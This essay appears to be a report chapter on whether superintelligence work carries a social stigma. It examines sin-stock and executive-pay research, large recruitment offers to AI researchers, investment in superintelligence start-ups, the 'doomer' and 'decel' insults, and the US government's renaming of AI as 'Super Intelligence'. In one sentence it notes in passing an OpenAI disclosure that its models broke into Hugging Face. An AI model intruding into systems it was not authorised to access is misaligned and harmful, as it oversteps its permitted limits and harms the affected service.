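When some investors refuse to own a company, the others have to hold more of it than they would like, and they want a higher return for doing so. Suppose a company will pay a dividend of $4 a share next year, and the dividend grows by 4 percent a year. In a standard formula, the share price is next year's dividend divided by the gap between the return investors require and the growth rate. If they require 12 percent, the share is worth $4 ÷ 0.08, or $50. If they require 14 percent, it is worth $4 ÷ 0.10, or $40, which is a fifth less even though the company is as profitable as before.

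*The price of sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) looked for this effect by comparing 193 American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies with companies in similar businesses, such as food, soft drinks and hotels. Between 1965 and 2006, investors valued the "sin" companies about 15 to 20 percent lower than their finances would predict, and the shares returned roughly 2.5 to 3.4 percent a year more. Institutions held about 23 percent of the shares, against 28 percent for the comparison companies. Banks, insurers, pension funds and universities, which the public can easily criticise, accounted for most of the gap. Mutual funds and hedge funds did not clearly avoid the shares.

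Tobacco shares lagged the market while a stigma against smoking was forming. Medical reports began to damage tobacco's reputation in 1947, and in 1965 Congress required health warnings on cigarette packets. Over those years the shares lagged by about 3 percent a year, or roughly 40 percent in all. The companies recovered some standing in the late 1950s by falsely claiming that filters prevented lung cancer, but few people believed this by the early 1960s. Hong and Kacperczyk caution that the business changed over the period. News about cancer would also have worried investors who had no moral objection to smoking.

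Other researchers doubt that investors earn anything extra for holding companies with a bad reputation. *Sin Stocks Revisited* (Blitz and Fabozzi, 2017) found that the higher returns disappear after accounting for how profitable the companies are and how much they invest. That result does not explain why pension funds and universities own fewer of the shares. Disapproval can also be intense without moving prices much. Hong and Kacperczyk cite a study of the boycott of apartheid South Africa, which found little discernible effect on the value of companies that did business there, because their South African operations were small.

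### How stigma changes pay

Adam Smith thought that disgrace explained "the exorbitant rewards of players, opera-singers, opera-dancers", and predicted that their pay would fall if the public came to respect them. *Social stigma and executive compensation* (Novak and Bilinski, 2018) tested a modern version of this idea on 82,625 annual pay records for executives at large American companies from 1992 to 2012. After allowing for company size, performance, risk and other influences, it found that executives in alcohol, tobacco and gambling earned about $279,000 a year more than others in early-1980s dollars, or 24 percent of average pay. The premium was about $643,000 in tobacco and less than $200,000 in each of the other two.

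Rare skills could explain a premium like this, so Novak and Bilinski looked for cases where skills would not explain it. Finance chiefs do much the same work in every industry, yet those in the stigmatised industries also earned more. Tobacco executives earned a larger premium in states that spent more on discouraging smoking. Executives' pay rose when they joined a stigmatised company and fell when they left one. Chief executives in these industries also held 14 percent fewer seats on other companies' boards, and executives who left had 68 percent lower odds of finding a new job within five years.

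The finding has held up in some places but not others. Chen, Shen and Wang (2023) also found that managers in the three industries were paid more, and that their pay rose faster with company performance. But *Are there any negative career consequences for executives* reports no significant difference in pay and no lasting harm to careers, contrary to the American results. Admiration seems to have the opposite effect to stigma, as *The impact of firm prestige on executive compensation* (2026) finds that chief executives of companies on Fortune's most-admired list earn 8 percent less.

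Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, compared the wages of ordinary workers in Switzerland with people's ratings of how moral or immoral various industries were. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived immorality went with wages 7 to 15 percent higher. To test whether immorality was the cause, they set up labour markets in a laboratory. Some volunteers competed for jobs giving honest advice, and others for jobs giving dishonest advice, which cost the client money and reduced a donation for malaria treatment. Both jobs took the same effort, but wages for the dishonest work stayed higher round after round.

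People who had lied more readily in an earlier game were more likely to get the dishonest jobs. In a second experiment, refusing such a job could not reduce the number of people doing it, and anyone who took it could pay to reduce the harm. People with stronger moral concerns still tended to stay away. Many of them evidently didn't want to do the work themselves, even when someone else would. If AI researchers are similar, the argument that someone worse will build superintelligence first might not persuade those who think building it is wrong.

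Schneider and colleagues' model also explains why a stigma might not raise pay at all. Employers have to pay enough to attract the last person they need to hire. If a laboratory needs 50 researchers, and 200 capable ones feel no shame about the work, it can fill its jobs without paying extra to offset the stigma, however many others would refuse.

### What Meta offered

Much of the talk about researchers' pay began with a claim Altman made on his brother's podcast in June 2025. He said Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses as high as $100 million, and even more in annual pay, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says Meta Offered OpenAI Staffers $100 Million Bonuses* (2025). Altman was competing with Meta for those people, and the story flattered the ones who had stayed. Shibu (2025) reported in *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’* that Andrew Bosworth,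 Meta's technology chief, told employees Altman was "being dishonest".

According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, Bloomberg reported that Meta had agreed to pay Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on AI models, $200 million over several years. *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (Fortune, 2025) put the top packages at more than $300 million over four years. The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. Jin and Hagey (2025) wrote in *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass* that it could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years if he received top bonuses and Meta's shares rose extraordinarily.

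Meta called that description "inaccurate and ridiculous". The exact sums are uncertain, but Bosworth acknowledged that the company was hiring for a small number of leadership roles and that those people "command a premium".

Disgrace can't explain most of this money. In 2016 Tulloch was earning about $800,000 a year at Facebook, now Meta. The 2025 offer reportedly could have paid him up to $250 million a year, roughly 300 times as much. A 24 percent premium, like the one Novak and Bilinski found, would have raised his 2016 pay to just under $1 million. Nearly all of the increase must have come from companies placing a higher value on such researchers. The offer could still include a premium for disgrace, and at 24 percent that premium could be worth tens of millions of dollars a year.

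### Splitting one pay package

Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down $125 million from Meta and then accepted $250 million after meeting Zuckerberg, Oneindia reported. The table hypothetically divides the $250 million between pay for his scarce skills and compensation for working on something disreputable, using the premiums that researchers have found in other industries.

| Assumed stigma premium | Pay for scarce skills | Compensation for stigma |
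|---|---|---|
| None | $250 million | $0 |
| 7 percent (low Swiss estimate) | $234 million | $16 million |
| 15 percent (high Swiss estimate) | $217 million | $33 million |
| 24 percent (American executives) | $202 million | $48 million |

Every row adds up to $250 million, so we can't tell from the size of the package which is right. To choose between them, we would need to know what Deitke could have earned for equally difficult work that nobody disapproved of. Hong and Kacperczyk could compare brewers with soft-drink makers, but the highest bidders for researchers like Deitke are mostly pursuing superintelligence themselves, so a stigma on that goal would raise all their offers together.

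He may have turned down the first offer because he guessed that Meta would pay more, because he valued what he was already doing, or because he had doubts about Meta in particular. The second $125 million is therefore not necessarily a measure of reluctance to work on superintelligence. Schneider and colleagues mention that Facebook struggled to attract top recruits after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of users. Meta could have to pay a premium because of Facebook's past, for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

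### Why people refused

Many researchers turned Meta down. By August 2025 it had approached more than 100 OpenAI employees and hired at least 10, according to Jin and Hagey. Those figures don't give a refusal rate, because Meta may not have made offers to everyone it approached. Meta had also contacted more than a dozen of the roughly 50 people at Thinking Machines, and none had left. *Meta's Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (TechRepublic, 2025) cites a Wired report that some of them had turned down offers ranging from $200 million to more than $1 billion.

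Researchers' reasons for staying at OpenAI suggest that superintelligence attracted them. According to Jin and Hagey's sources, they thought OpenAI was the closest to AGI, preferred a smaller company and did not want their work to serve a product funded by advertising, so if there was a stigma, it was attached to advertising. Altman, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman says Meta is offering obscene $100M bonuses*, similarly said that his staff thought OpenAI had "a much better shot" at superintelligence. He had an interest in saying so, but the journalists' sources broadly agree with him.

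Some of the refusals did not last. Tulloch joined Meta a few months later, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Reuters reported that his old company said he had left for "personal reasons". In January 2026 several important employees of Thinking Machines went back to OpenAI (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*). These researchers could choose between employers, whereas executives who leave tobacco companies struggle to find new jobs. But those employers were in the same business, so the researchers' mobility shows only that builders of superintelligence do not look down on one another.

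Even people who left a laboratory over safety often kept building AI. Amodei took some of OpenAI's top researchers with him to found Anthropic, and Sutskever left to found SSI. People who quit a cigarette company in disgust do not usually start another one. The more than 1,200 employees who asked in July 2026 for the means to slow AI down were still working at the leading laboratories. Some employees have also endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. Signing a statement is weaker evidence of shame than giving up a salary, though a public appeal against an employer's interests can also harm the employees who sign it.

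SSI's staff come closest to hiding where they work. Jin and Hagey reported that the company discourages them from naming it on their LinkedIn profiles. It does so partly to stop competitors from finding and hiring them, but an outsider couldn't distinguish this from an engineer concealing her employer out of shame.

All of these people had already chosen to work on advanced AI. If the work put other people off, as the dishonest jobs did in the laboratory experiments, they would have gone into different fields and Meta would never have contacted them. The staff's contentment is therefore weak evidence of how graduates in general see the work.

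### What investors have paid

Investors have shown little sign of distaste for the pursuit of superintelligence. The table lists some of the larger sums raised by startups that aim to build superintelligence or self-improving AI.

| Company | Money raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| SSI, September 2024 | $1 billion | about $5 billion |
| SSI, April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion |
| Thinking Machines | $2 billion | $12 billion (January 2026) |
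| Recursive Superintelligence, 2026 | $650 million | $4.65 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence, 2026 | $1.1 billion | not reported |
| Discovery Loop, 2026 | $1 billion | not reported |

SSI had ten employees at the time of its first round, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026). Its valuation rose more than sixfold in seven months. In July 2026, when SSI still had no product or revenue, the chipmaker Nvidia made an investment that SSI called "substantial" and said would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year (Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Neither company disclosed the amount, but Bloomberg and the Financial Times put it at $5 billion, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026), which adds that SSI had raised $7 billion before the deal. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language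 model* (2026) reported that by late August SSI seemed close to unveiling a language model.

Companies working on recursive self-improvement raised more than $5 billion between January and mid-October 2026, according to an incomplete tally in 虎嗅网's *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026), although none had yet made the method work from end to end. Their backers include mainstream firms such as Google, Nvidia and the venture capital firm Sequoia. Suppliers have also been willing to work with them. Recursive Superintelligence committed $410 million, about two-thirds of its funding, to a single computing deal with Amazon (Dina (2026), *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal*). Its chief executive, Richard Socher, dismisses predictions of catastrophe as "very elaborate, very creative sci-fi scenarios" (quoted in Lichtenberg (2026), *Richard Socher’s startup is teaching AI to build itself*).

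So far, these sums are hard to reconcile with Miller's prediction that disgust would cut laboratories off from money and services. Tobacco shares lagged while smoking was becoming disreputable, whereas SSI's value rose sharply. OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken into Hugging Face did not stop Nvidia from investing in SSI six days later. But Nvidia and SSI had probably been negotiating for some time, and fear of other laboratories might even make one called "Safe" more attractive.

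The valuations don't rule out a milder stigma. If stigma lowered SSI's valuation by 20 percent, the top of the range Hong and Kacperczyk found, the company would otherwise have been valued at $40 billion rather than $32 billion. SSI has no revenue, so its value depends almost entirely on guesses about the future, and nobody can say which figure is right.

The price of a private company also reflects only the views of investors who agreed to buy. If thirty funds turned SSI down on principle and three accepted, the valuation would reflect only the views of those three. Venture capital firms resemble the hedge funds in Hong and Kacperczyk's study, which were willing to own stocks that pension funds avoided. Nvidia has a further reason to invest, because AI laboratories spend much of their money on chips.

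### What would settle it

The pay of people without scarce skills would reveal more about stigma than Tulloch's or Deitke's. An accountant at SSI does much the same work as an accountant at a company that makes payroll software. If SSI had to pay accountants 10 or 20 percent more, after allowing for hours, location and the risk that the company might fail, a shortage of AI researchers could not explain the difference. The same comparison would work for lawyers, receptionists and cooks.

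A recruitment survey could measure disapproval directly. Researchers could ask computer science students to rate the morality of working on superintelligence, weapons, tobacco and ordinary software, as Schneider and colleagues did for Swiss industries, and then ask what salary they would need for each job. They could also test two versions of a job advertisement that differ only in whether they name superintelligence as the goal. If fewer qualified people answered the version that named it, or if they asked for more money, naming the goal would be making recruitment harder. Refusal rates would also help if companies recorded why each person declined and whether they accepted a similar job elsewhere.

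Companies sometimes report the problem themselves. According to Schneider and colleagues, British American Tobacco and Philip Morris both told shareholders in 2015 that their industry's image made recruitment harder. A similar warning from an AI company, specifically about superintelligence, would be strong evidence of a stigma, because companies are reluctant to tell investors that people are ashamed to work for them.

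To tell whether investors discount companies that use the word "superintelligence", researchers would have to separate reactions to the word from reactions to other news released at the same time. Zuckerberg's 2025 letter on personal superintelligence doesn't allow this, because Meta reported its quarterly results that day. Share ownership may be better evidence than share prices. If pension funds and universities held noticeably fewer shares in companies pursuing superintelligence than in similar technology companies, while hedge funds held as many, investors would be treating superintelligence much as they treat tobacco.

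## "Doomer" and "decel": stigma aimed at advocates of restraint

Companies pursuing superintelligence have had little trouble attracting staff and money, so they do not seem to face much stigma, but their critics may. Since 2023, investors, White House officials and industry-linked political groups have called people who want to slow AI down "doomers", "decels", cultists and fear-mongers. If those names damage the reputations of people who advocate restraint, a norm against superintelligence will be harder to establish.

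### Where the words came from

The word "doomer" predates the AI debate and was not originally an insult. By 2008, people in internet forums were using it for those who expected oil to run short and society to collapse, and some accepted the name. One self-described doomer in Canada ran a website that encouraged readers to adapt their homes for the apocalypse and to consider not having children. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan drew the doomer as a man in his twenties who had stopped trying. The word then spread to people who thought climate catastrophe was unavoidable. The climate scientist Michael Mann objected to "doomist" writing because he thought it would lead to inaction. "Doomer" in the sense of someone who has given up is a poor description of AI campaigners who lobby for a treaty.

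"Decel", short for decelerationist, is what supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, call their opponents. E/acc is an online movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Its name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts human extinction from AI among its concerns. A pseudonymous user called Beff Jezos announced e/acc on Twitter in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Jezos turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. The investor Joe Lonsdale describes e/acc as a "cultural counterforce to the degrowth and doomer movements".

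The movement offered arguments as well as insults. Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, start from a theory in physics that matter tends to organise itself into forms that capture and use up energy, and they regard life, intelligence and capitalism as products of this tendency. They also cite a theorem from genetics that a population adapts faster the more its members vary in fitness, and infer that heavy regulation slows civilisation down by making everyone do the same thing. They have no particular loyalty to biological life and expect intelligence to move into machines. One reader responded by imagining a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is for her nutrients to return to the soil. The objection is a good one because the notes give no reason why people should want whatever physics favours.

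Supporters, including the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, added "e/acc" to their social media profiles. Adler-Nissen would call this pride, because they were advertising the attitude that alarmed their critics.

### Andreessen's manifesto

In June 2023, Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz was investing heavily in AI start-ups, called people who warn of an AI catastrophe a "cult". A week earlier, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a statement that ranked the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Silicon Republic's *A16z's Marc Andreessen speaks out against AI doomer cults* (2023) quotes Andreessen as writing that "AI risk doomers" had "whipped themselves into a frenzy". He added that their donors had until recently included Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive then awaiting trial for fraud.

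In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (October 2023) wrote that his enemies were "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He listed "existential risk" first among the names for what he considered a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign", along with "sustainability" and "tech ethics". But he also described the people who held these ideas as "captured" and suffering from "ressentiment", a mixture of resentment, bitterness and rage.

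He also argued that slowing AI would lead to deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved "is a form of murder". This accusation is much harsher than "doomer", which makes a person look silly. It treats restraint as a serious wrong, much as Miller hoped people would come to see building AGI.

### From Silicon Valley to the White House

Officials in Trump's second administration adopted the same themes. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, complained that international efforts to govern AI maintained "a general atmosphere of fear".

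In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI and cryptocurrency czar, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Pietsch (2025) in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He meant that Anthropic was frightening people to get rules that would hurt smaller competitors. A month later he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. The phrase takes Eisenhower's "military-industrial complex", a warning about the people who built weapons, and applies it to people who object to building AI.

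The attacks intensified in September 2026. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a thread that drew 173 million views and set off weeks of press coverage of AI's dangers. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk then asked the industry to slow down. Two days later, Trump called people who wanted a slowdown a negative force, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026).

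On 14 September, Trump posted that the warnings were part of a "sick conspiracy". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he grouped them with climate change and the Russia investigation as hoaxes. The same day, he phoned Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia, during a live interview at a technology conference and assured the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over". Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had already suggested that the alarm was a "psyop", or psychological operation. Sacks also suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

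Officials then singled out effective altruists. On 16 September, an account linked to the Department of War posted that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". The text appeared over a picture of Trump with a raised fist (Mathur, 2026, *P(doom)*). The next day, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. By October, Trump himself was calling critics "the enemy", according to Salon's *Tech leaders embrace Trump's "super intelligence"* (2026).

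### Who spread the attacks

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, tried to find out where the hostility on Twitter was coming from. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts, identify dozens of accounts promoting the backlash, and sort their posts into nine lines of attack. One was that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", and another was that AI safety is tied to the "woke left". All nine spiked immediately after Coxon resigned.

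Many of the busiest accounts had links to the White House, the AI industry or political groups that work on the industry's behalf. These groups included Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, which are affiliated with the industry, and Alliance for the Future, which opposes regulation and does not disclose its donors. Andreessen Horowitz, which published the manifesto, funds some of this political work.

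Johnston is a critic of the industry, and he was bound to find hostility because he searched for it, so his method can't show how much of the public conversation was hostile. One of the nine lines of attack he identified is an ordinary policy argument, that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. Links to the industry also don't prove that anyone coordinated the posts, and some of the most active commentators had no known links. Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are promoting warnings about AI too, so each side has some evidence for accusing the other of running a paid campaign.

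### How the labels work

Calling someone a "doomer" replaces the question of whether AI could escape human control with the question of what sort of person worries about it. Suppose a surveyor tells a couple that the roof beams of a house are rotten, and the seller replies that the surveyor is a gloomy man who gets paid for finding faults. Both may be right, but the couple are now thinking about the surveyor when they should be looking at the beams.

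Most people can't check claims about superintelligence, so they have to judge the people making them. This makes labels like "doomer" and "decel" more effective, but it also means that asking who funds a campaign can be a fair question.

Critics have applied different labels to different advocates of restraint. Andreessen explained campaigners' sincerity by calling them a cult, which would also make their agreement with one another weak evidence that they are right. That explanation is less convincing for the head of a company worth billions, whose critics prefer to accuse him of scheming to keep out competitors. Giving up a salary by resigning is normally good evidence of sincerity, unless the resignation was staged. The cult and scheming charges are hard to make against the same person, because only a cultist would believe the warnings. Andreessen avoided this problem in 2023 by accusing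 the campaigners of fanaticism and the large companies of wanting a "cartel".

The labels also lump very different opinions together. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He could think humanity will probably survive and still be labeled a doomer, just like a protester who is certain it won't. "Decel" covers both someone who wants to ban superintelligence and someone who wants only the waiting periods that Amodei proposed, which makes the milder position look as extreme as a ban.

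### Campaigners against the bomb

Early in the Cold War, opponents of nuclear weapons faced worse than labels like "doomer" and "decel". In 1951 the US government prosecuted W. E. B. Du Bois, the Black scholar and civil rights leader, as an unregistered foreign agent because his organisation had circulated a Soviet-backed petition against the bomb. A judge acquitted him. In 1960 a senator alleged that communists had infiltrated SANE, a leading American group against nuclear testing. SANE responded by barring communists, which split its supporters.

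The accusers were partly right, since the Soviet Union backed the petition for its own purposes. But strontium-90 was getting into milk regardless of who organised the petition. The accusations hurt individuals and divided the movement, but they did not stop the taboo from forming. Labels such as "doomer" could likewise harm their targets without protecting the pursuit of superintelligence for long.

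### Whether the labels still bite

A fear is harder to dismiss as fringe when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic voice it. Trump's comparison with climate change may not do much to discredit it either. The comparison discredits the warnings for people who think climate change is a hoax, but it may make them more believable to people who accept climate science. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), published in *The Nation* on the day Trump posted, used the same comparison against people who dismiss AI risk. The label "denier" works in the same way as "doomer".

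There is little sign that people are using "doomer" less. Johnston's count, which covers only a few weeks, points to a surge in September 2026. Officials may have preferred "effective altruist" that month because many voters worry about AI but few know any effective altruists. Platformer's headline applied "doomer" to the Trump administration, which suggests that the industry's allies are no longer the only people using the word.

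Few of the people called "doomers" over AI have clearly taken pride in the label, as some peak-oil doomers did. AI researchers use "p(doom)" as ordinary shorthand for their estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and they state their estimates without embarrassment. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, complains that Hubinger gave his as if it were "a fun little factoid". This frankness suggests that the insult carries little shame among colleagues, though it doesn't show that they have embraced it.

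"Doomer" may carry more stigma elsewhere. At a talk by Paris Marx, a left-wing critic of the technology industry, Wennerberg asked why people who fear extinction and people who protest against data centres have so little to do with each other. The audience laughed. Marx has called the apocalyptic scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that advertises the companies' products. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) similarly argued that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and military AI. In November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) distinguished "AI safety" from "AI doom", which leaves room for someone to favour precautions without being a doomer.

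A full stigma, in Adler-Nissen's sense, would also lower people's standing, but the best-known people to voice these fears have lost little of theirs. Amodei still runs one of the leading AI companies. Activists without such positions have less protection from ridicule, as do Republican politicians, who would risk Trump's anger by siding with them.

### A feared norm or a deviant opinion

The insults could mean that the industry and its allies fear a norm against superintelligence. If the industry is heading off a stigma, attacks should grow as critics gain influence, and they did in June 2023 and September 2026. But people also rebut claims that are in the news, whether or not they feel threatened. Regulation could cost companies money, so they would have reason to resist it even if nobody thought their work shameful. And e/acc began in 2022, before any large public campaign against superintelligence,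 so some of the hostility probably started as a quarrel within Silicon Valley.

Alternatively, restraint may be the deviant position, and the insults may only express what most listeners already think. The laughter at Marx's talk supports this better than anything Sacks has said, because that audience had no obvious stake in the industry. But Marx and Lennard also criticize AI companies. They find the prophecy of extinction absurd, not the wish to restrain the companies. "Doomer" may therefore work as an insult where "decel" does not. Polls suggest that public unease is widespread, so "decel" could describe a large part of the population, and it is hard to shame people for an opinion that most of their neighbours share.

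Researchers could test the two interpretations by showing people the same warning about superintelligence, describing its author to some as an AI safety researcher and to others as an AI doomer. If uncommitted readers trusted the warning less when its author was called a doomer, the label would still be effective. If the label made no difference, or made readers suspicious of whoever wrote the description, it would be losing its effect.

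Politicians' disclaimers would also help show which position carries a stigma. A senator who says "I'm no doomer, but" before asking for safety tests expects the label to hurt. If senators who oppose regulation began promising that they took the danger seriously, the pressure would be on them instead. Election advertising offers a similar test. A political group trying to defeat a candidate who wants to slow AI down would attack that position if it thought voters despised restraint. If it ran advertisements about taxes or crime instead, it probably expected voters to agree with the candidate about AI.

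## How the US and Chinese governments speak of advanced AI

Donald Trump called warnings about AI a hoax on 14 September 2026. Eight days later he renamed AI after superintelligence, the technology those warnings are about. American officials have mostly boasted about pursuing superintelligence. If they felt a stigma against it, they would be more likely to make excuses. Chinese officials have hardly mentioned superintelligence, which is harder to interpret.

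### American talk of dominance before the renaming

The boldest early text came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024, the commissioners proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, which they defined as systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", a description of superintelligence. They wanted multi-year contracts for AI and cloud companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the project's supplies. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. He was justifying the project by pointing to a worse rival, but in the report the commissioners presented the race as an opportunity to lead, without apology.

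Trump's own documents of 2025 were as boastful but had a different aim. Three days after taking office he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The White House published the AI Action Plan that July. It opened by declaring a race for dominance and compared it to the space race, and most of its recommendations concerned data centres, exports and deregulation. In November Trump launched the Genesis Mission (text in Ballotpedia, *Launching the Genesis Mission*). He compared it to the Manhattan Project too, but its purpose was to use AI for scientific discovery in the national laboratories. An order of December 2025 promised "dominance across many domains" (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*).

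These texts celebrate leading the world in AI, but none states a goal of building superintelligence. They are therefore poor evidence of whether the two governments favor or oppose building it. A president can boast about having the best AI industry without taking a view on superintelligence.

By June 2026 the US government was giving security more weight. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump credited America's lead in AI to its refusal to stifle innovation with regulation, but the first tasks he set were defensive. Officials had 30 days to prioritise the cybersecurity of national security and Defense Department systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*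 (2026), the White House called him "the most forward leaning President on innovation in American history".

In June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped the word "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre still tested advanced models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks.

### How AI became "Super Intelligence"

Trump seems to have wanted a grander term before he settled on this one. In September 2026 he asked his social media followers to choose among "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). He complained that "artificial intelligence" was inaccurate and "very ineloquent".

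In his UN speech of 22 September, Trump said he hoped the world's documents would adopt the term "super intelligence" along with America's. He called the technology "actually amazing, but we have to be careful", and said he would not "stifle growth" of something he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump tells the UN that AI is now ‘super intelligence’* that Trump also claimed a large lead over China and said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins". Stan found no official transcript and warned that news outlets' versions differed in places.

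Trump acknowledged in the speech that "every major new technology brings challenges, and super intelligence is no exception", but he again compared people who warn about AI to those who warn about global warming, according to The New Indian Express's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026).

A week later, Trump made the name official in an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). In another poll of his followers, "super" had beaten "superior" with 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes. The order mentions no other consultation, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The order required agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants kept the old term.

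Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, explains that the order gives SI the definition federal law already used for AI. A system therefore does not have to be more capable than before to qualify. The definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set, which includes spam filters and programs that recommend films. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until late November, to draft a new definition for Congress to consider.

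Agencies moved quickly but unevenly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary standards for AI, retitled its main AI page *Super intelligence* the day after the order. NASA employees described heavy pressure from the administrator, according to *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026). The Energy Department announced awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but half of the twelve projects it listed still had "AI" in their names. Giella (2026), who collected such cases in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, also reported that Trump had called anyone who kept using the old term "the enemy".

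The administration has also begun to describe its earlier AI policies as work on superintelligence. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the home page of an official site, says, "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." Read on its own, this is the plainest declaration any government has made that it is pursuing superintelligence, but the site largely applies the new term to existing AI policy. It lists the Genesis Mission and a 2025 order on exporting American AI as SI programmes, though neither had used the term. It also predicts that whoever builds the largest "SI ecosystem" will set global standards, a prediction the AI Action Plan had made in nearly the same words in July 2025 about the largest "AI ecosystem".

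### Why the name matters for a norm

A norm against building superintelligence needs a name that distinguishes it from other AI. If a government called all AI "superintelligence", a campaign against superintelligence would sound like a threat to ordinary AI products. A company building actual superintelligence could say, truthfully by the government's usage, that it was building superintelligence just as many other companies were.

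The same confusion now threatens the campaign against superintelligence, because a taboo would depend on people distinguishing superintelligence from ordinary software. In federal agencies' vocabulary, a bill to ban superintelligence sounds like a bill to ban chatbots, medical software and a schools competition called the Presidential SI Challenge. A company trying to build a machine far beyond human ability can also describe itself as one more SI company.

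Even if the White House uses the word "superintelligence" loosely, the legal effect should be small, because Sanders and Casar define the term in their bill and a court would apply that definition. Loose usage is more likely to weaken a stigma, which works through conversation, where people don't look up legal definitions.

It is unclear whether Trump meant to blur the distinction. Politico, as relayed by Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), described the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". The timing supports that description. Trump introduced the new name in a speech rejecting international control, within two weeks of the laboratory heads' call for a slowdown. Lance Ulanoff of TechRadar, whom Stan cites, thought the real message of the speech was that Trump did not want AI regulated at home or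 abroad.

Trump most likely offered "extreme intelligence" because he wanted a more impressive name for something he was promoting, and the confusion over terms was a side effect. His stated reason, that "artificial" sounds fake, is about marketing, and he has renamed the Gulf of Mexico and the Department of Defense in the same spirit. A strategist trying to make the word "superintelligence" sound less alarming would hardly have chosen "extreme intelligence" instead. The confusion would still make it harder for a norm against superintelligence to form, but it would not show that the government feared such a norm.

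The new name could also backfire. People who had no opinion about artificial intelligence in schools may not want superintelligence there. In *No, It's Not "Super Intelligence"*, published in a Catholic magazine, Sammons (2026) argued that Trump's renamings are usually fairly harmless but that this one could do wide-ranging damage. Trump himself said on 4 December that AI "might be too super" sometimes, and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

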